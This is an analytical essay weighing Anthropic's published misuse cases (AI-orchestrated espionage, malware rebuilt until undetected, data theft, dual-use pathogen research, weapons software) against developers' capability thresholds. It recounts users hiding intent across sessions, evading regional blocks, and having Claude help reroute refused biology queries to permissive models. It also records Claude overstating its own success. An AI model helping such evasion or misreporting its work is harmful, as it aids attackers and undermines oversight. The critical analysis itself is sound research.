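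Anthropic made one public correction, on 14 November, a day after publication. It changed the peak of the attack in its summary post from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second", which is slower by a factor of perhaps a thousand. The error matters because the full report treats the tempo as proof that the model was working autonomously. Several requests a second is still faster than anyone can type, so software must have been sending them. But an ordinary script can also send requests that fast, so the tempo is no evidence about who was making the decisions.

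### The dispute over GTG-1002

Many security researchers objected that they could not check Anthropic's account. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher quoted in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, pointed out that the report had no indicators of compromise and that defenders could already detect the techniques it described. Another specialist, who goes by djnn, listed what such reports normally contain, including domain names, file fingerprints and the attackers' tools, and found none of it in this one. *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, from The Stack, adds that Anthropic did not name any of the open-source tools the attackers used.

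Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had agreements, but had not wanted to make them public. Graham later said that the recipients included other leading AI developers. This sharing largely answers the practical complaint, since the recipients can look for the attackers, but everyone else still has to rely on Anthropic's account.

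Published indicators would have settled less than the critics implied, because indicators could not have shown what Claude did. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, asked for prompts, code samples and failures, which were more relevant, because without them outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which "could have been done with standard tooling".

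The Stack contrasted Anthropic's report with one that the security firm Volexity had published a month earlier, about a group it calls UTA0388 and believes to be linked to China. Volexity published the group's methods and technical traces, which are good evidence of the attacks. It was also highly confident that the group used language models, but it had to infer this from signs such as nonsensical decisions and the pace and variety of the campaigns, and it warned that no single sign could be conclusive. Anthropic had direct evidence of AI use but published almost nothing with which to verify the attacks. Matching records of both kinds from one operation would be far more convincing than either kind alone.

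Other critics doubted how autonomous the campaign was. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, said the campaign looked like a hybrid, with people supervising the critical decisions. She found the 90% figure hard to accept, given how often Claude's errors needed correcting. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought many of the details were plausible but the overall account was probably overstated.

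Klein conceded much of this. He told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part and that people had done it. He also said that Claude waited for a person to review its survey of a target before testing for weaknesses, and that for such reasons Anthropic hadn't called the operation fully automatic. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the word "autonomous", which Anthropic has used loosely. In August it stressed Claude's strategic decisions in the extortion case. In November, when presenting a more automated case, it wrote that humans had "remained very much in the loop" in the earlier one.

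Critics are right that the attackers used only known tools, and Anthropic agrees. Its report says that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source software, and Graham testified that the campaign produced no fundamentally new techniques. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, told Live Science that the attacks were trivial and that the worrying part was the AI's orchestration of them. He is right to focus on orchestration if the threshold concerns scaling up attacks. Mitrokotsa's objection is more damaging. She argued that existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar efficiencies. If she is right, the uplift was small, but neither she nor Anthropic offered a measurement of it.

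Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic has commercial and political interests in how lawmakers see AI risk. Those interests are a reason to want independent checks, but they are not evidence that the campaign didn't happen.

Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group seeking secrecy would probably have built something in-house, so perhaps this one wanted the US government to notice. If so, the campaign would be a poor guide to what Chinese state hackers usually do, but it would still be evidence of what Claude can do.

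### The Russian espionage actor GTG-20006

Anthropic's September 2026 cases include many of the technical traces that critics had found lacking in November. One case concerns GTG-20006, a suspected Russian state espionage operation. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian state hacking group.

Espionage groups have traditionally built their own malware, used it until security products began to detect it, and then rebuilt it by hand. GTG-20006 used AI agents to automate this cycle. The agents monitored whether security products flagged the group's malware, changed and rebuilt any flagged malware until the product no longer detected it, and then prepared it for use again. Other automated workflows registered internet domains, sent phishing emails and watched for victims who had fallen for them.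 AI also ran commands inside victims' networks and extracted hundreds of gigabytes of data.

People intervened mainly to adjust the written instructions that drove these workflows, though Anthropic notes that the AI moved through victims' networks "under the actor's direction". Anthropic's account mostly refers to "AI" and only occasionally to "Claude", so it is unclear whether the group also used other models.

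Anthropic counts more than 20 organisations as targets, a figure that includes planning and scouting as well as live attacks. The group took email records from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. It exported the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the development kit for a drone's vision system. It also took a database with more than 300,000 national identity records from a technology authority in North Africa. It took control of systems at three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels to reach the devices of guests it was interested in, such as Ukrainian officials.

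Outsiders have more evidence to examine than they had for GTG-1002. Anthropic names the malware families, lists indicators of compromise and points to a July 2026 Microsoft report on the method used in the hotel attacks, which Microsoft called CaptiveCrunch. But only Anthropic can see how the work was divided between Claude and its users.

Anthropic's boldest claim in the case is that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders", because attackers can now rebuild their malware faster than defenders can learn to detect it. Its next sentences qualify this with "at least in theory". Anthropic describes agents designed to keep trying until the malware passed, but doesn't report how often they succeeded. The group could already rebuild malware, so the uplift is the difference between the old turnaround time and the new one, and Anthropic gives neither.

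### The ShinyHunters affiliates, GTG-50014

The other September case involves ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data in bulk and demanding money not to leak it. Anthropic banned several clusters of suspected affiliates. The clusters used different tools and methods, but Anthropic judged from their approaches and aims that they belonged to one operation.

Their attacks usually began with a stolen password or access key. One French-speaking affiliate ran a system that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and used an off-the-shelf scanner to search them for keys that developers had left in the code. Anthropic's description of the system does not distinguish what Claude did from what ordinary scripts did.

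Claude's role after the attackers got inside is clearer. An operator would often set a general goal, such as retrieving data from a group of targets, and let Claude examine each system, write and run scripts, and report back, repeating these steps until the task was done. Anthropic writes that the operator often may not have understood the victim's systems at all. Of the four cases, this one comes closest to showing a model supplying skill that its user lacked. Claude had a smaller role in another of the break-ins, where the attacker got in through a flaw in a website and Claude helped with reconnaissance, access keys and tools for copying data.

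The results were large:

- From a technology provider, the affiliates took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records.
- At an airline, they reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records, though Anthropic does not say how many they copied.
- Through one software provider, they extracted the data of roughly 200 of its customers. They also took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which keep users signed in, from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Anthropic says that AI agents did nearly all of this work.
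- Through a different software provider, they took data from thousands of its customers.

As proof, Anthropic published internet addresses that the attackers used, places where they stored stolen data and the identifiers of their Telegram groups, but it did not name the victims. It labelled some results as the attackers' own claims, including that two of the companies they extorted had also paid them rewards for reporting security flaws. This careful labelling suggests that Anthropic had better evidence for the results it stated without such a label.

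### Judging uplift by speed, scale and depth

Anthropic's September report discusses uplift more explicitly than earlier reports, but it does not define its three measures (speed, scale and depth) or score any case on them. The table groups some of the published details by the measure each seems to fit, and gives the comparison needed to turn each detail into a measurement.

| Measure | Detail from the cases | Missing comparison |
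|---|---|---|
| Speed | GTG-50014 went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours | How long the same affiliate, or a similar one, needed without Claude |
| Scale | GTG-50014 took the data of about 200 organisations through one software provider | How many organisations such thefts reached before; a breached provider can expose its customers however the attacker got in |
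| Depth | GTG-20006 spent several days taking apart a drone's vision system, and recovered its design, parts and suppliers | Whether the group's own engineers could have done this, and how long they would have taken |

None of the cases has a comparison group. Anthropic instead relies on its investigators' judgement of what such work used to require. It writes that a hacktivist, some financially motivated individuals and a state espionage operator each ran campaigns that "even just a year ago" would have needed many skilled operators and specialist knowledge.

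That baseline is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier reports. By September 2025, Anthropic had already reported that a lone criminal was using Claude to do the work of a team. But "a year ago" may mean a year before the individual attacks, some of which date from December 2025. For those attacks, the baseline would be the end of 2024, before the cases Anthropic described in 2025. Either way, the comparison measures the change between two generations of AI tools, plus whatever else changed in that year, whereas Google DeepMind's thresholds require a comparison with no AI.

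Some of the examples also support Anthropic's heading, "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", better than others. A state espionage operator is a sophisticated attacker, and the ShinyHunters collective had carried out large thefts before. The hacktivist is a better example because one person attacked European political organisations and exploited a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress on at least four sites. However, Anthropic says little about what the hacktivist could already do, and the hacktivist had built a custom scanner to find exposed keys.

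Experienced investigators' judgement still has some value. It is probably most reliable on speed, because Anthropic's records show when each command was run and specialists know roughly how long an unaided intruder takes. Depth is the hardest to judge from logs, because a user who asks Claude to explain an obscure system may not understand it or may only want to save time.

The affiliates worked with their own tools and routines, so some may have adopted AI earlier than others. A better test could compare affiliates who were using AI with those who weren't, looking at how quickly they moved from first access to theft and how many victims they reached. This would give a rough estimate of $Y_0$. Anthropic can't do this alone because it doesn't see criminals who never used Claude, but firms that investigate break-ins for victims might see both groups. The estimate would still be imperfect, since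 the keenest adopters may also be the best hackers.

### GTG-1002 as evidence of a crossed threshold

Of the four cases, GTG-1002 has received the most outside scrutiny and has the most detailed account of who did what, so it is a reasonable case for comparing how a model was used with the severity a threshold describes. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, so the closest available comparisons are OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's cyber uplift level.

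There is strong evidence that the group used Claude, because Anthropic had access to the accounts and the commands. But the full report and the summary post refer only to "Claude" and "Claude Code", so readers cannot tell which model the case is evidence about.

The broad account of Claude's role is also credible. Even Mitrokotsa, who doubted the 90% figure, accepted that Claude had mapped networks, scanned for flaws, generated exploits and collected passwords. Neither standard depends on a percentage, so the dispute over the 80% or 90% figure matters less here than it did in the press.

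The attacks' success is less certain. Anthropic's investigators "validated" a handful of intrusions, which was necessary because Claude's own reports of success were unreliable. But Anthropic does not explain how they did so and names no victim who could confirm an intrusion. CyberScoop mistakenly reported that the group had breached at least 30 organisations, which is the number it targeted.

The case does not show that Google DeepMind's threshold was met, because that threshold depends on uplift and the only evidence that the group needed the model is the estimate of a ten-person team. A state-backed group that could build the framework could presumably also have found ten hackers, in which case Claude saved it salaries and time but did not give it a new ability. Savings can count as uplift if they lead to many more attacks, but Anthropic has no figure for how many attacks the group would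 have made without Claude.

OpenAI's High level is easier to reach, because one way to meet it is to automate the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws. By Anthropic's account, Claude did this on live networks and a person spent a few minutes approving each attack. If the account is accurate, that is fairly strong evidence for this part of the definition. The other route, automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, is further off. People chose the targets and approved each escalation, and Anthropic does not describe how well defended the breached systems were. (Large companies and government agencies run neglected servers too.)

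The evidence is weakest on severity. GTG-1002 stole data from a handful of organisations, which falls far short of the severe harm that OpenAI's levels concern. To infer a capability for such harm from this case, an analyst has to assume that the same abilities would also work against, say, a power grid or thousands of companies at once. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that most of the roughly 30 attempts failed. Those failures would be the best guide to whether the assumption is reasonable, but Anthropic's report does not explain what stopped them.

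## Case reports of biological and conventional weapons work

Biological misuse is the only one of the seven harm areas in Anthropic's September 2026 report for which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have capability thresholds. A well-documented biological case could therefore matter more than any of the hacking cases. The report describes five biological cases, and Anthropic believes it is the first in the private sector to publish evidence of this kind. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant to cause harm.

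### The five biological cases

Anthropic withheld the institutions, the countries, and the exact agents and techniques, so only an outline of each case is public. The chikungunya case concerns gain-of-function research, which means genetically altering an organism to give it a new or stronger property.

| Research | Claude models | What the classifier did | Help from Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus: gain-of-function work on spread and immune evasion | Not named | Blocked the requests for a grant application | Later, editing of research outputs |
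| Avian influenza: adaptation to mammals | Sonnet 4, then Haiku 4.5 | Kept the work off stronger models, by Anthropic's account | Planning, data analysis and editing |
| Orthopoxviruses: genes that disable immune defences | Opus 5 | Did not block the work | A complete grant application |
| Venom toxins: a search for painkillers and other drugs | Not named | Mostly let the work through | An atlas of toxins and software to optimise them |
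| Bacterial and other toxins, and a viral protein: redesign by computer | Not named | Mostly let the work through | Research help and progress reports |

The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when the classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. Chikungunya is a mosquito-borne virus that can cause months of severe pain. The application appeared to come from civilian researchers but listed a military research institute as the work site, so Anthropic investigated further. It traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic does not sell Claude.

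Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and then changed the platform to send sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the operator had presented as a fix for excessive refusals. Claude also edited outputs from the chikungunya research, and Anthropic infers from this that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

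The case is good evidence that the classifier can stop a dangerous request and that a determined customer can go elsewhere. But Claude never answered the request that caused the alarm, so the case is poor evidence about capability. Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic did not say which other model received the refused questions or whether it answered them.

Anthropic's classifier barely impeded the two toxin projects. Anthropic says this was by design, because the classifier is meant to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It therefore targets the kind of danger described by CB-1, the threshold for non-novel weapons. Its letting these projects through is not evidence that they fell below CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons.

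### Bird flu on a weak model, poxviruses on a strong one

The avian influenza researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The research concerned a type of virus that has killed about half of the people with confirmed infections but does not yet spread efficiently between people. Anthropic thinks the plan was at a very early stage, although labels in the data suggested that the group probably had samples of the virus.

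All of the messages went to Sonnet 4 or, after its retirement, Haiku 4.5, both in Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic attributes this to its classifiers, which block such work on stronger models, but it does not describe any attempt by this researcher to use a stronger model.

Anthropic estimates that Claude gave "primarily clerical assistance". The label is a little odd, since the help included study design and advice on which experiments to prioritise. The company supports its estimate by noting that neither model can perform expert-level biology research. It must know this mostly from other evidence, such as tests, so the estimate does not independently measure what the models contributed.

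Even if the estimate is right, it is weak evidence about stronger models. An analyst should expect clerical help from Haiku 4.5 whether or not Opus 5 could replace a leading virologist, so the likelihood ratio for any claim about Opus 5 is close to 1. The classifiers also create a selection effect by pushing the most dangerous research towards the weakest models, so the cases with the most alarming subjects will tend to involve the least capable help. Someone who judged Claude by those cases alone would underestimate the strongest models, and better classifiers would make the error worse.

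The poxvirus case involved a much stronger model and a milder project. The applicant, at a state-associated laboratory, proposed to identify genes that orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox and mpox viruses, use to shut down one of the body's antiviral defences, and to confirm that removing such a gene weakens the virus in mice. Opus 5 drafted the entire application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plans. The classifier did not trigger because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.

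An hour is very fast for a grant application, but a bad application can be written quickly. Anthropic gives no expert's opinion of the result and does not say how much material the applicant supplied or whether anyone funded the project. The case shows that Opus 5 can quickly produce all the parts of an application, but the report does not establish whether the science was any good, which is the more important question.

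CB-2 is the relevant threshold, because CB-1 concerns help for people with basic training and this applicant described access to high-containment facilities. CB-2 concerns whether a model can stand in for a rare, world-leading specialist, and choosing a hypothesis and designing experiments is at least the kind of work that could test this. To turn the case into evidence, Anthropic could have virologists blindly grade applications written by Opus 5, by one of the best models of 2023 and by an experienced scientist. If the graders could not tell Opus 5's application from the scientist's but easily spotted the older model's, that would be a serious warning about CB-2.

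Anthropic's strictest biology safeguards are on Fable 5, not Opus 5. The company launched Fable 5 with restrictions on a wide range of dual-use biology questions because it could no longer rule out that its current models would meaningfully help a sophisticated user. Neither case involves Fable 5, so neither can resolve that uncertainty.

### Why dual use makes the cases hard to read

Research is dual-use when the same results could serve peaceful or hostile ends. The poxvirus project is a clear example, because knowing which genes disable an immune defence helps someone who wants to weaken a virus and equally helps someone who wants to preserve its ability to disable that defence or transfer the ability to another virus.

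A developer usually can't tell from its logs whether a scientist intends research to be used for weapons. Anthropic's Jacob Klein said of the chikungunya project, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised" (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, first published by the New York Times). He still found it concerning that a military institution was doing such research.

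Anthropic argues that sophisticated actors hide their intent, so openly malicious users are often amateurs. It adds that scientists can work for a weapons programme without knowing it. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. Both points are reasonable, but if weapons scientists' requests look just like civilian ones, a harmless-looking log is not evidence of either weapons work or civilian work.

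The scientists' efforts to avoid detection seem more telling. Wain-Hobson, a critic of gain-of-function research, complained in *Anthropic Park 2* that commentators had ignored how the scientists in all five cases tried to hide their identities and get round guardrails. He thought these were "hardly traits of conscientious researchers". Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that evasion could indicate a weapons programme, but that scientists might also do it just to get the best tools for their work.

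Koblentz has the better of this argument where the evasion is geographical. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in these regions, so anyone there who uses it must get round the block, whatever their purpose:

$$\frac{P(\text{evades block} \mid \text{weapons work})}{P(\text{evades block} \mid \text{civilian work})} = \frac{1}{1} = 1$$

This kind of evasion is therefore not evidence of purpose. In the chikungunya and poxvirus cases, a reseller also did the hiding for many customers at once, so the secrecy may reflect its business more than any one scientist's wishes. People can also have innocent reasons for avoiding refusals. According to Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*, a Greek account of a report in the journal *Science*, the virologist Kristian Andersen said that Claude could block even a comparison of the genomes of two Ebola strains.

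One of the toxin researchers told Claude to keep the descriptions of a bacterial toxin and viral proteins vague in quarterly progress reports. A regional block does not explain this request, but ordinary confidentiality might, so it is a modest reason for suspicion.

Doubt about a user's purpose matters less when judging whether a model has reached a capability threshold than when deciding whether to ban the user. If a model can do a leading specialist's work on a vaccine, it can probably do some of the same work on a weapon. Legitimate research might be better evidence about CB-2 than suspected misuse, because honest scientists can say openly whether the model's ideas worked. But civilian projects normally stop before the work that turns a pathogen into a weapon, and CB-2 covers deployment as well as design. Anthropic does not describe Claude helping with deployment in any of the five cases.

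### The 30-day sweep and Anthropic's own reading

Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity that it associated with "adversarial state institutions". It found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential.

The sweep is useful because it started from institutions and so picked up harmless projects as well as worrying ones, whereas Anthropic chose the five case studies to illustrate a problem. Anthropic does not give the number of dual-use projects. If "most" means more than half of 35, there were at most 17, and there may have been only three or four. Anthropic also could not count scientists whose institutions it failed to identify, and a search that starts from state institutions will not find the lone novice of CB-1.

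News reports made the result sound worse. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* described all of the roughly 35 efforts as involving potentially concerning activity. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that, according to the company, the five cases "provide evidence of capability". In the original, that phrase refers to evaluations, the tests developers run on their own models. The error makes cases about who wants to use Claude look like evidence of its capabilities.

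Anthropic concludes from these cases that state actors of concern run significant dual-use research and routinely evade its access controls to use Claude for it. It does not take the cases as evidence of imminent biological threats that Claude is making worse. The cases support Anthropic's conclusion fairly well, though "routinely" rests on five examples and a sweep with few published details. They are evidence that these actors want to use Claude and can get access to it, which could be true even if the model were well below a capability threshold.

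### What biosecurity specialists made of the cases

Two specialists who reviewed the report before its release gave the most alarmed responses. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, told Volz that the findings were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw real-world evidence in the report that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens. Weber's description goes further than the report, since Anthropic does not say that any of the scientists were developing weapons.

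Koblentz told Gounder that nobody could determine from the report whether or how this research related to a state weapons programme. He would want to know about the researchers' publications, the institution, its funding and whether the country has an active programme. He also noted that the US military sponsors research on infectious diseases that threaten its troops. Anthropic may know some of these things, but outside specialists cannot check because the company withheld the names. Its reason is a decent one, since naming scientists who may be innocent could put them in danger.

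Other specialists addressed uplift, which bears more directly on a threshold. Marc Eloit, a virologist retired from the Institut Pasteur, said in a comment reproduced by Wain-Hobson that he had seen nothing in the report's cases that scientists couldn't have done without AI, but that AI does put such protocols within reach of more people. His first point counts against large uplift for experts. His second is a worry about novices, and these five cases offer no evidence for it. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, thought that current chatbots had not fundamentally changed the threat from biological weapons, though models built specifically for biology might.

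In his earlier essay, *Anthropic Park*, Wain-Hobson found the bird flu project strange because other groups had published similar work in 2012 and 2013. If he is right, the researcher could have learned much from those papers, and the uplift from Claude would be smaller still. He suspected that the group might want a more dangerous virus. Andersen, by contrast, regarded many or all of the experiments as basic biology, according to Dnews. They disagree about the purpose and value of the research, and neither claims to have measured Claude's contribution.

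*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, an article in War on the Rocks, argues that AI tools already let moderately skilled people alter existing viruses but cannot invent new ones from nothing, and that any attacker would still need physical supplies. That danger might be closer to CB-1 than to CB-2. However, the article's main example is a company's use of specialised biochemistry models, so it is weak evidence about a general chatbot such as Claude.

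Wain-Hobson relays a BBC report about a user whose intent seems more clearly hostile, who had tried to get Gemini to provide a full guide to making weaponised biological agents. Someone who asks so openly may well be the kind of amateur the lower thresholds describe. But the request alone is no evidence of Gemini's ability. Evidence of that would be an answer that specialists judged correct and useful, ideally with some sign that the user could follow it.

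### The guided rocket in Yemen

Purpose is much easier to establish in Anthropic's six conventional weapons cases, a category the company had not reported before. The weapons work is mostly explicit, so the main uncertainties are how much Claude contributed and whether the results worked.

The most advanced case is GTG-87001, a group in northern Yemen with three weapons programmes: a guided rocket that used a computer of the kind found in phones, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle. Anthropic does not identify the group, but Volz writes that the context points clearly to the Houthis, a militia backed by Iran.

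The group used Claude Code in place of human software engineers to develop the programs that steer and stabilise a vehicle in flight. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and another reviewing the code. The group concealed the purpose of the work and divided it between sessions so no single session revealed the whole project. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all.

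The group test-fired a guided rocket and returned within hours to ask Claude what had gone wrong, which suggests the test failed. Anthropic learned of this result only because the group wanted more help, so a successful launch might not have appeared in its records.

The failure is weaker evidence against Claude's ability than it looks. A rocket can fail because of its motor, its wiring or its assembly, and Anthropic does not report the cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rocket with sound guidance software fails half of its first tests for other reasons, while one with bad software fails nine times out of ten. An analyst who began with a 50% probability that the software was sound should lower it only to

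$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9} \approx 0.36$$

A success would have raised it to about 0.83. The safeguards are another complication, because the group was using a version of Claude that refused many of its requests.

No developer has a dedicated threshold for conventional weapons, but one modelled on CB-1 might cover a model that significantly helps a small team without guidance engineers to build a working guided weapon. The Yemen case would not meet this threshold, because the only reported test apparently failed. It is also unclear whether the team lacked the skills. Anthropic says that Claude replaced human software engineers, but also that the people in its weapons development cases already had expertise in the hardware and firmware. A similar case with a successful flight, and good evidence that nobody in the group could have written the software, would come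 close to meeting the threshold.

A threshold could instead specify a task that a model must perform, as OpenAI's cyber levels do. For example, it might require a model to develop working guidance software from a general goal, with no specialist directing it. The division of labour between copies of Claude suggests that the group delegated a lot, but Anthropic had a limited view of the wider programme and does not say how often people corrected the work. The long-range missile and the glide vehicle provide no evidence on this question, because the report describes them only as programmes and aims and mentions no test of either.

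### The other five weapons cases

Three of the remaining cases are from China and two are from Russia. The table compares each case with the same hypothetical threshold of significant help towards a working weapon.

| Case | Claude's part | How far the work got | What it would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-17001, China: anti-torpedo system | A specification, a proposal of more than 200 pages and pieces of the control software | Documents for a manufacturer's approval | Faster paperwork and some coding; no evidence of a working weapon |
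| GTG-27005, Russia: swarm of attack drones | The core software, including target selection and detonation with no human decision | Simulation, with some code loaded onto real circuit boards | Substantial engineering help; no reported flight |
| GTG-17002, China: electronic warfare and attacks on air defences | About 16 software modules, revised through 12 versions | A targeting suite whose default scenario had 12 targets in Taiwan | Help with planning attacks, if the suite's calculations were accurate |
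| GTG-27006, Russia: buying goods with military uses | Supplier searches, tender documents and emails that hid the end users | At least one order described as already shipped | Clerical help with evading trade controls |
| GTG-17003, China: intelligence on directed-energy weapons | Research in public sources and briefings for leaders | Finished reports, one of 23 pages | Faster intelligence work; nothing about building a weapon |

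The drone swarm case comes closest after the Yemen case. Anthropic believes a small freelance team built the swarm, but could not verify the team's claims of Russian state funding. It rated the swarm's systems on the Technology Readiness Level scale, a standard measure that runs from a basic idea to a proven system. These ratings show how finished a weapon is but not how much uplift Claude provided, because a skilled team could reach the same level without it.

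In the electronic warfare case, the researcher also ran another model on an internal network and connected the software to it, so Anthropic can see what Claude wrote but not necessarily what the other model added.

A threshold would also have to state how much harm counts as severe. If it used OpenAI's standard of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, a single guided rocket would almost certainly fall short. A large drone swarm or a campaign against a country's air defences might meet it, but nobody has shown that the software in these cases would work in combat.

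Anthropic responded without needing a capability threshold. It has launched new classifiers to detect and block work on high-yield explosives and other weapons, and its researchers have built new tests of how well models can locate targets and develop conventional weapons.

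## Counts and risk scores drawn from banned accounts

Developers usually choose individual cases to describe because something about them stands out. A count across hundreds of banned accounts could show what attackers ordinarily ask a model to do, and whether that is changing. Anthropic has published one such count, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, in which Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from about a third to more than half within the year.

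That could indicate growing danger, and perhaps models approaching a threshold, depending on how Anthropic chose the accounts and what goes into the risk score.

### What the 832 accounts did

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its threat intelligence team's investigations. Guru and colleagues summarised what each account had done, identified the attack techniques in each summary and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. The catalogue sorts techniques under 14 tactics, which are an attacker's aims at different stages, such as getting into a network or avoiding detection. Verizon included some of the results in its 2026 breach report.

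The analysis produced 13,873 observations of 482 different techniques, an average of 16.7 per account. The median account used 16 distinct techniques, so an observation is probably one technique seen in one account, however often the user repeated it. If so, someone who had Claude write one malicious program counts the same as someone who had it write fifty.

| What the account used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
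|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Writing malware | 67.3% (560 accounts) |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a victim's machine | 55.9% |
| Moving from one machine to others inside a breached network | 6.5% (54 accounts) |

Most of this is preparation for an attack. Guru and colleagues infer that attackers use models less once they are inside a network and have to adapt to what they find there. That may be right, but Anthropic has no record of what happens after a user runs a finished script elsewhere. The 6.5% is therefore the share of accounts in which Anthropic saw Claude help with moving around a network, and is weak evidence of how many of the 832 users broke into one and moved around it.

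The 832 accounts are also only some of those that Anthropic investigated and banned for such activity. Guru and colleagues selected accounts with enough detail to map their techniques. This probably favours accounts that used Claude Code, which leaves fuller records than a chat. As a hypothetical example, if only half of all malicious accounts used Claude Code, but those accounts were four times as likely as the others to have enough detail, they would make up 80% of the sample, the share that Guru and colleagues found. The 80% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of malicious users who prefer the coding tool.

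### How the risk score works

Each account has a score from 0 to 100, which Anthropic calls the AI Risk Enablement Score. Guru and colleagues build it from three parts. The API mentioned in the table lets other software call Claude directly.

| Part | Points | What goes into it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | How clear the actor's intent is, their technical skill, outside intelligence about them, and their efforts to avoid detection |
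| Vulnerability | 0–35 | The model's capacity to enable the requested harm, and the riskiness of the interface, with the API and Claude Code scoring highest |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential effects, as Anthropic's classifiers and investigators judge them |

Anthropic adds the points together and sorts accounts into low, medium, high and critical risk according to the total.

Adding the components of a risk score is unusual. Conventional cyber risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so that the result is zero if any one is zero, because an attack that lacks any of them will fail. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a proposal for modelling the harm from AI misuse, similarly calculates expected yearly harm as the number of attacks times the chance that each succeeds times the harm per success.

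Guru and colleagues wanted a score that would still be useful when one part was missing or unclear. In one of their examples, an inexperienced user playing with a coding agent accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. The user has no malicious intent, so a multiplied score would be zero, yet Anthropic would want to know about the exploit. In the other example, someone openly sets out to build malware and succeeds, but has no known victim. If that account had 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact, adding would give 60, which is more useful for deciding whom to investigate than the 0 that multiplying would give.

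### Why a high score is not a crossed threshold

The scores measure how concerning a case is. The drawback of adding, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge, is that the scores "are not predictions of whether an attack will be successful". The espionage campaign GTG-1002, for example, has the maximum score of 100, although most of its attempted break-ins failed.

GTG-1002 scored 100, so it must also have received all 30 points for impact. It stole data from a handful of organisations, but an attack that killed thousands of people could not have scored higher. The scale therefore reaches its maximum well below the severe harm that OpenAI's thresholds concern.

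The score doesn't measure uplift either, because very different cases can have the same total. An expert spy who uses Claude mainly to tidy up scripts might score 33 for threat, 8 for vulnerability and 14 for impact. A beginner who gets a working exploit from Claude might score 10, 33 and 12. Both total 55 points, but only the beginner's case looks like substantial uplift.

Greater technical skill adds points under "threat", which moves the score in the wrong direction for measuring uplift. A skilled attacker can do more without the model, so the same result usually represents less uplift. The skill rating is also uncertain, because Claude bases it on the user's prompts and tools. An experienced hacker who hands a whole job to an agent in one short instruction might look like a beginner.

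Guru and colleagues nevertheless conclude that skill is a weak predictor of how much uplift a model might give. They removed skill from the score and found that it correlated only weakly with the rest of the score ($r = 0.28$, so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation). But the rest of the score included intent, evasion, the choice of interface and potential harm, so the weak correlation mostly reflects how concerning skilled and unskilled users are. Testing the claim about uplift would at least require comparing skill with the model's contribution alone.

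Similarly, they found that users who kept to the chat window had risk profiles statistically indistinguishable from those of users who kept to the API or coding tools, even though the score gives extra points for those two interfaces. Either the interface is worth few points, or the chat users in the sample scored higher on something else. The way Anthropic chose the accounts could easily have caused the latter. If chats usually leave less detail, the chat users who did leave enough may have been unusually active or blatant.

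Anthropic's shorter account of the study, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), reports that the least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic takes the small gap as a sign that AI can do technical work for an unskilled person. This is closer to evidence of uplift for novices, since using many techniques once took experience. However, users who asked for help with a technique may not have used it successfully, and Anthropic has no matching figures for unskilled attackers without AI. Guru and colleagues write only that, five years ago, 16 techniques "may have signaled" a mature operation.

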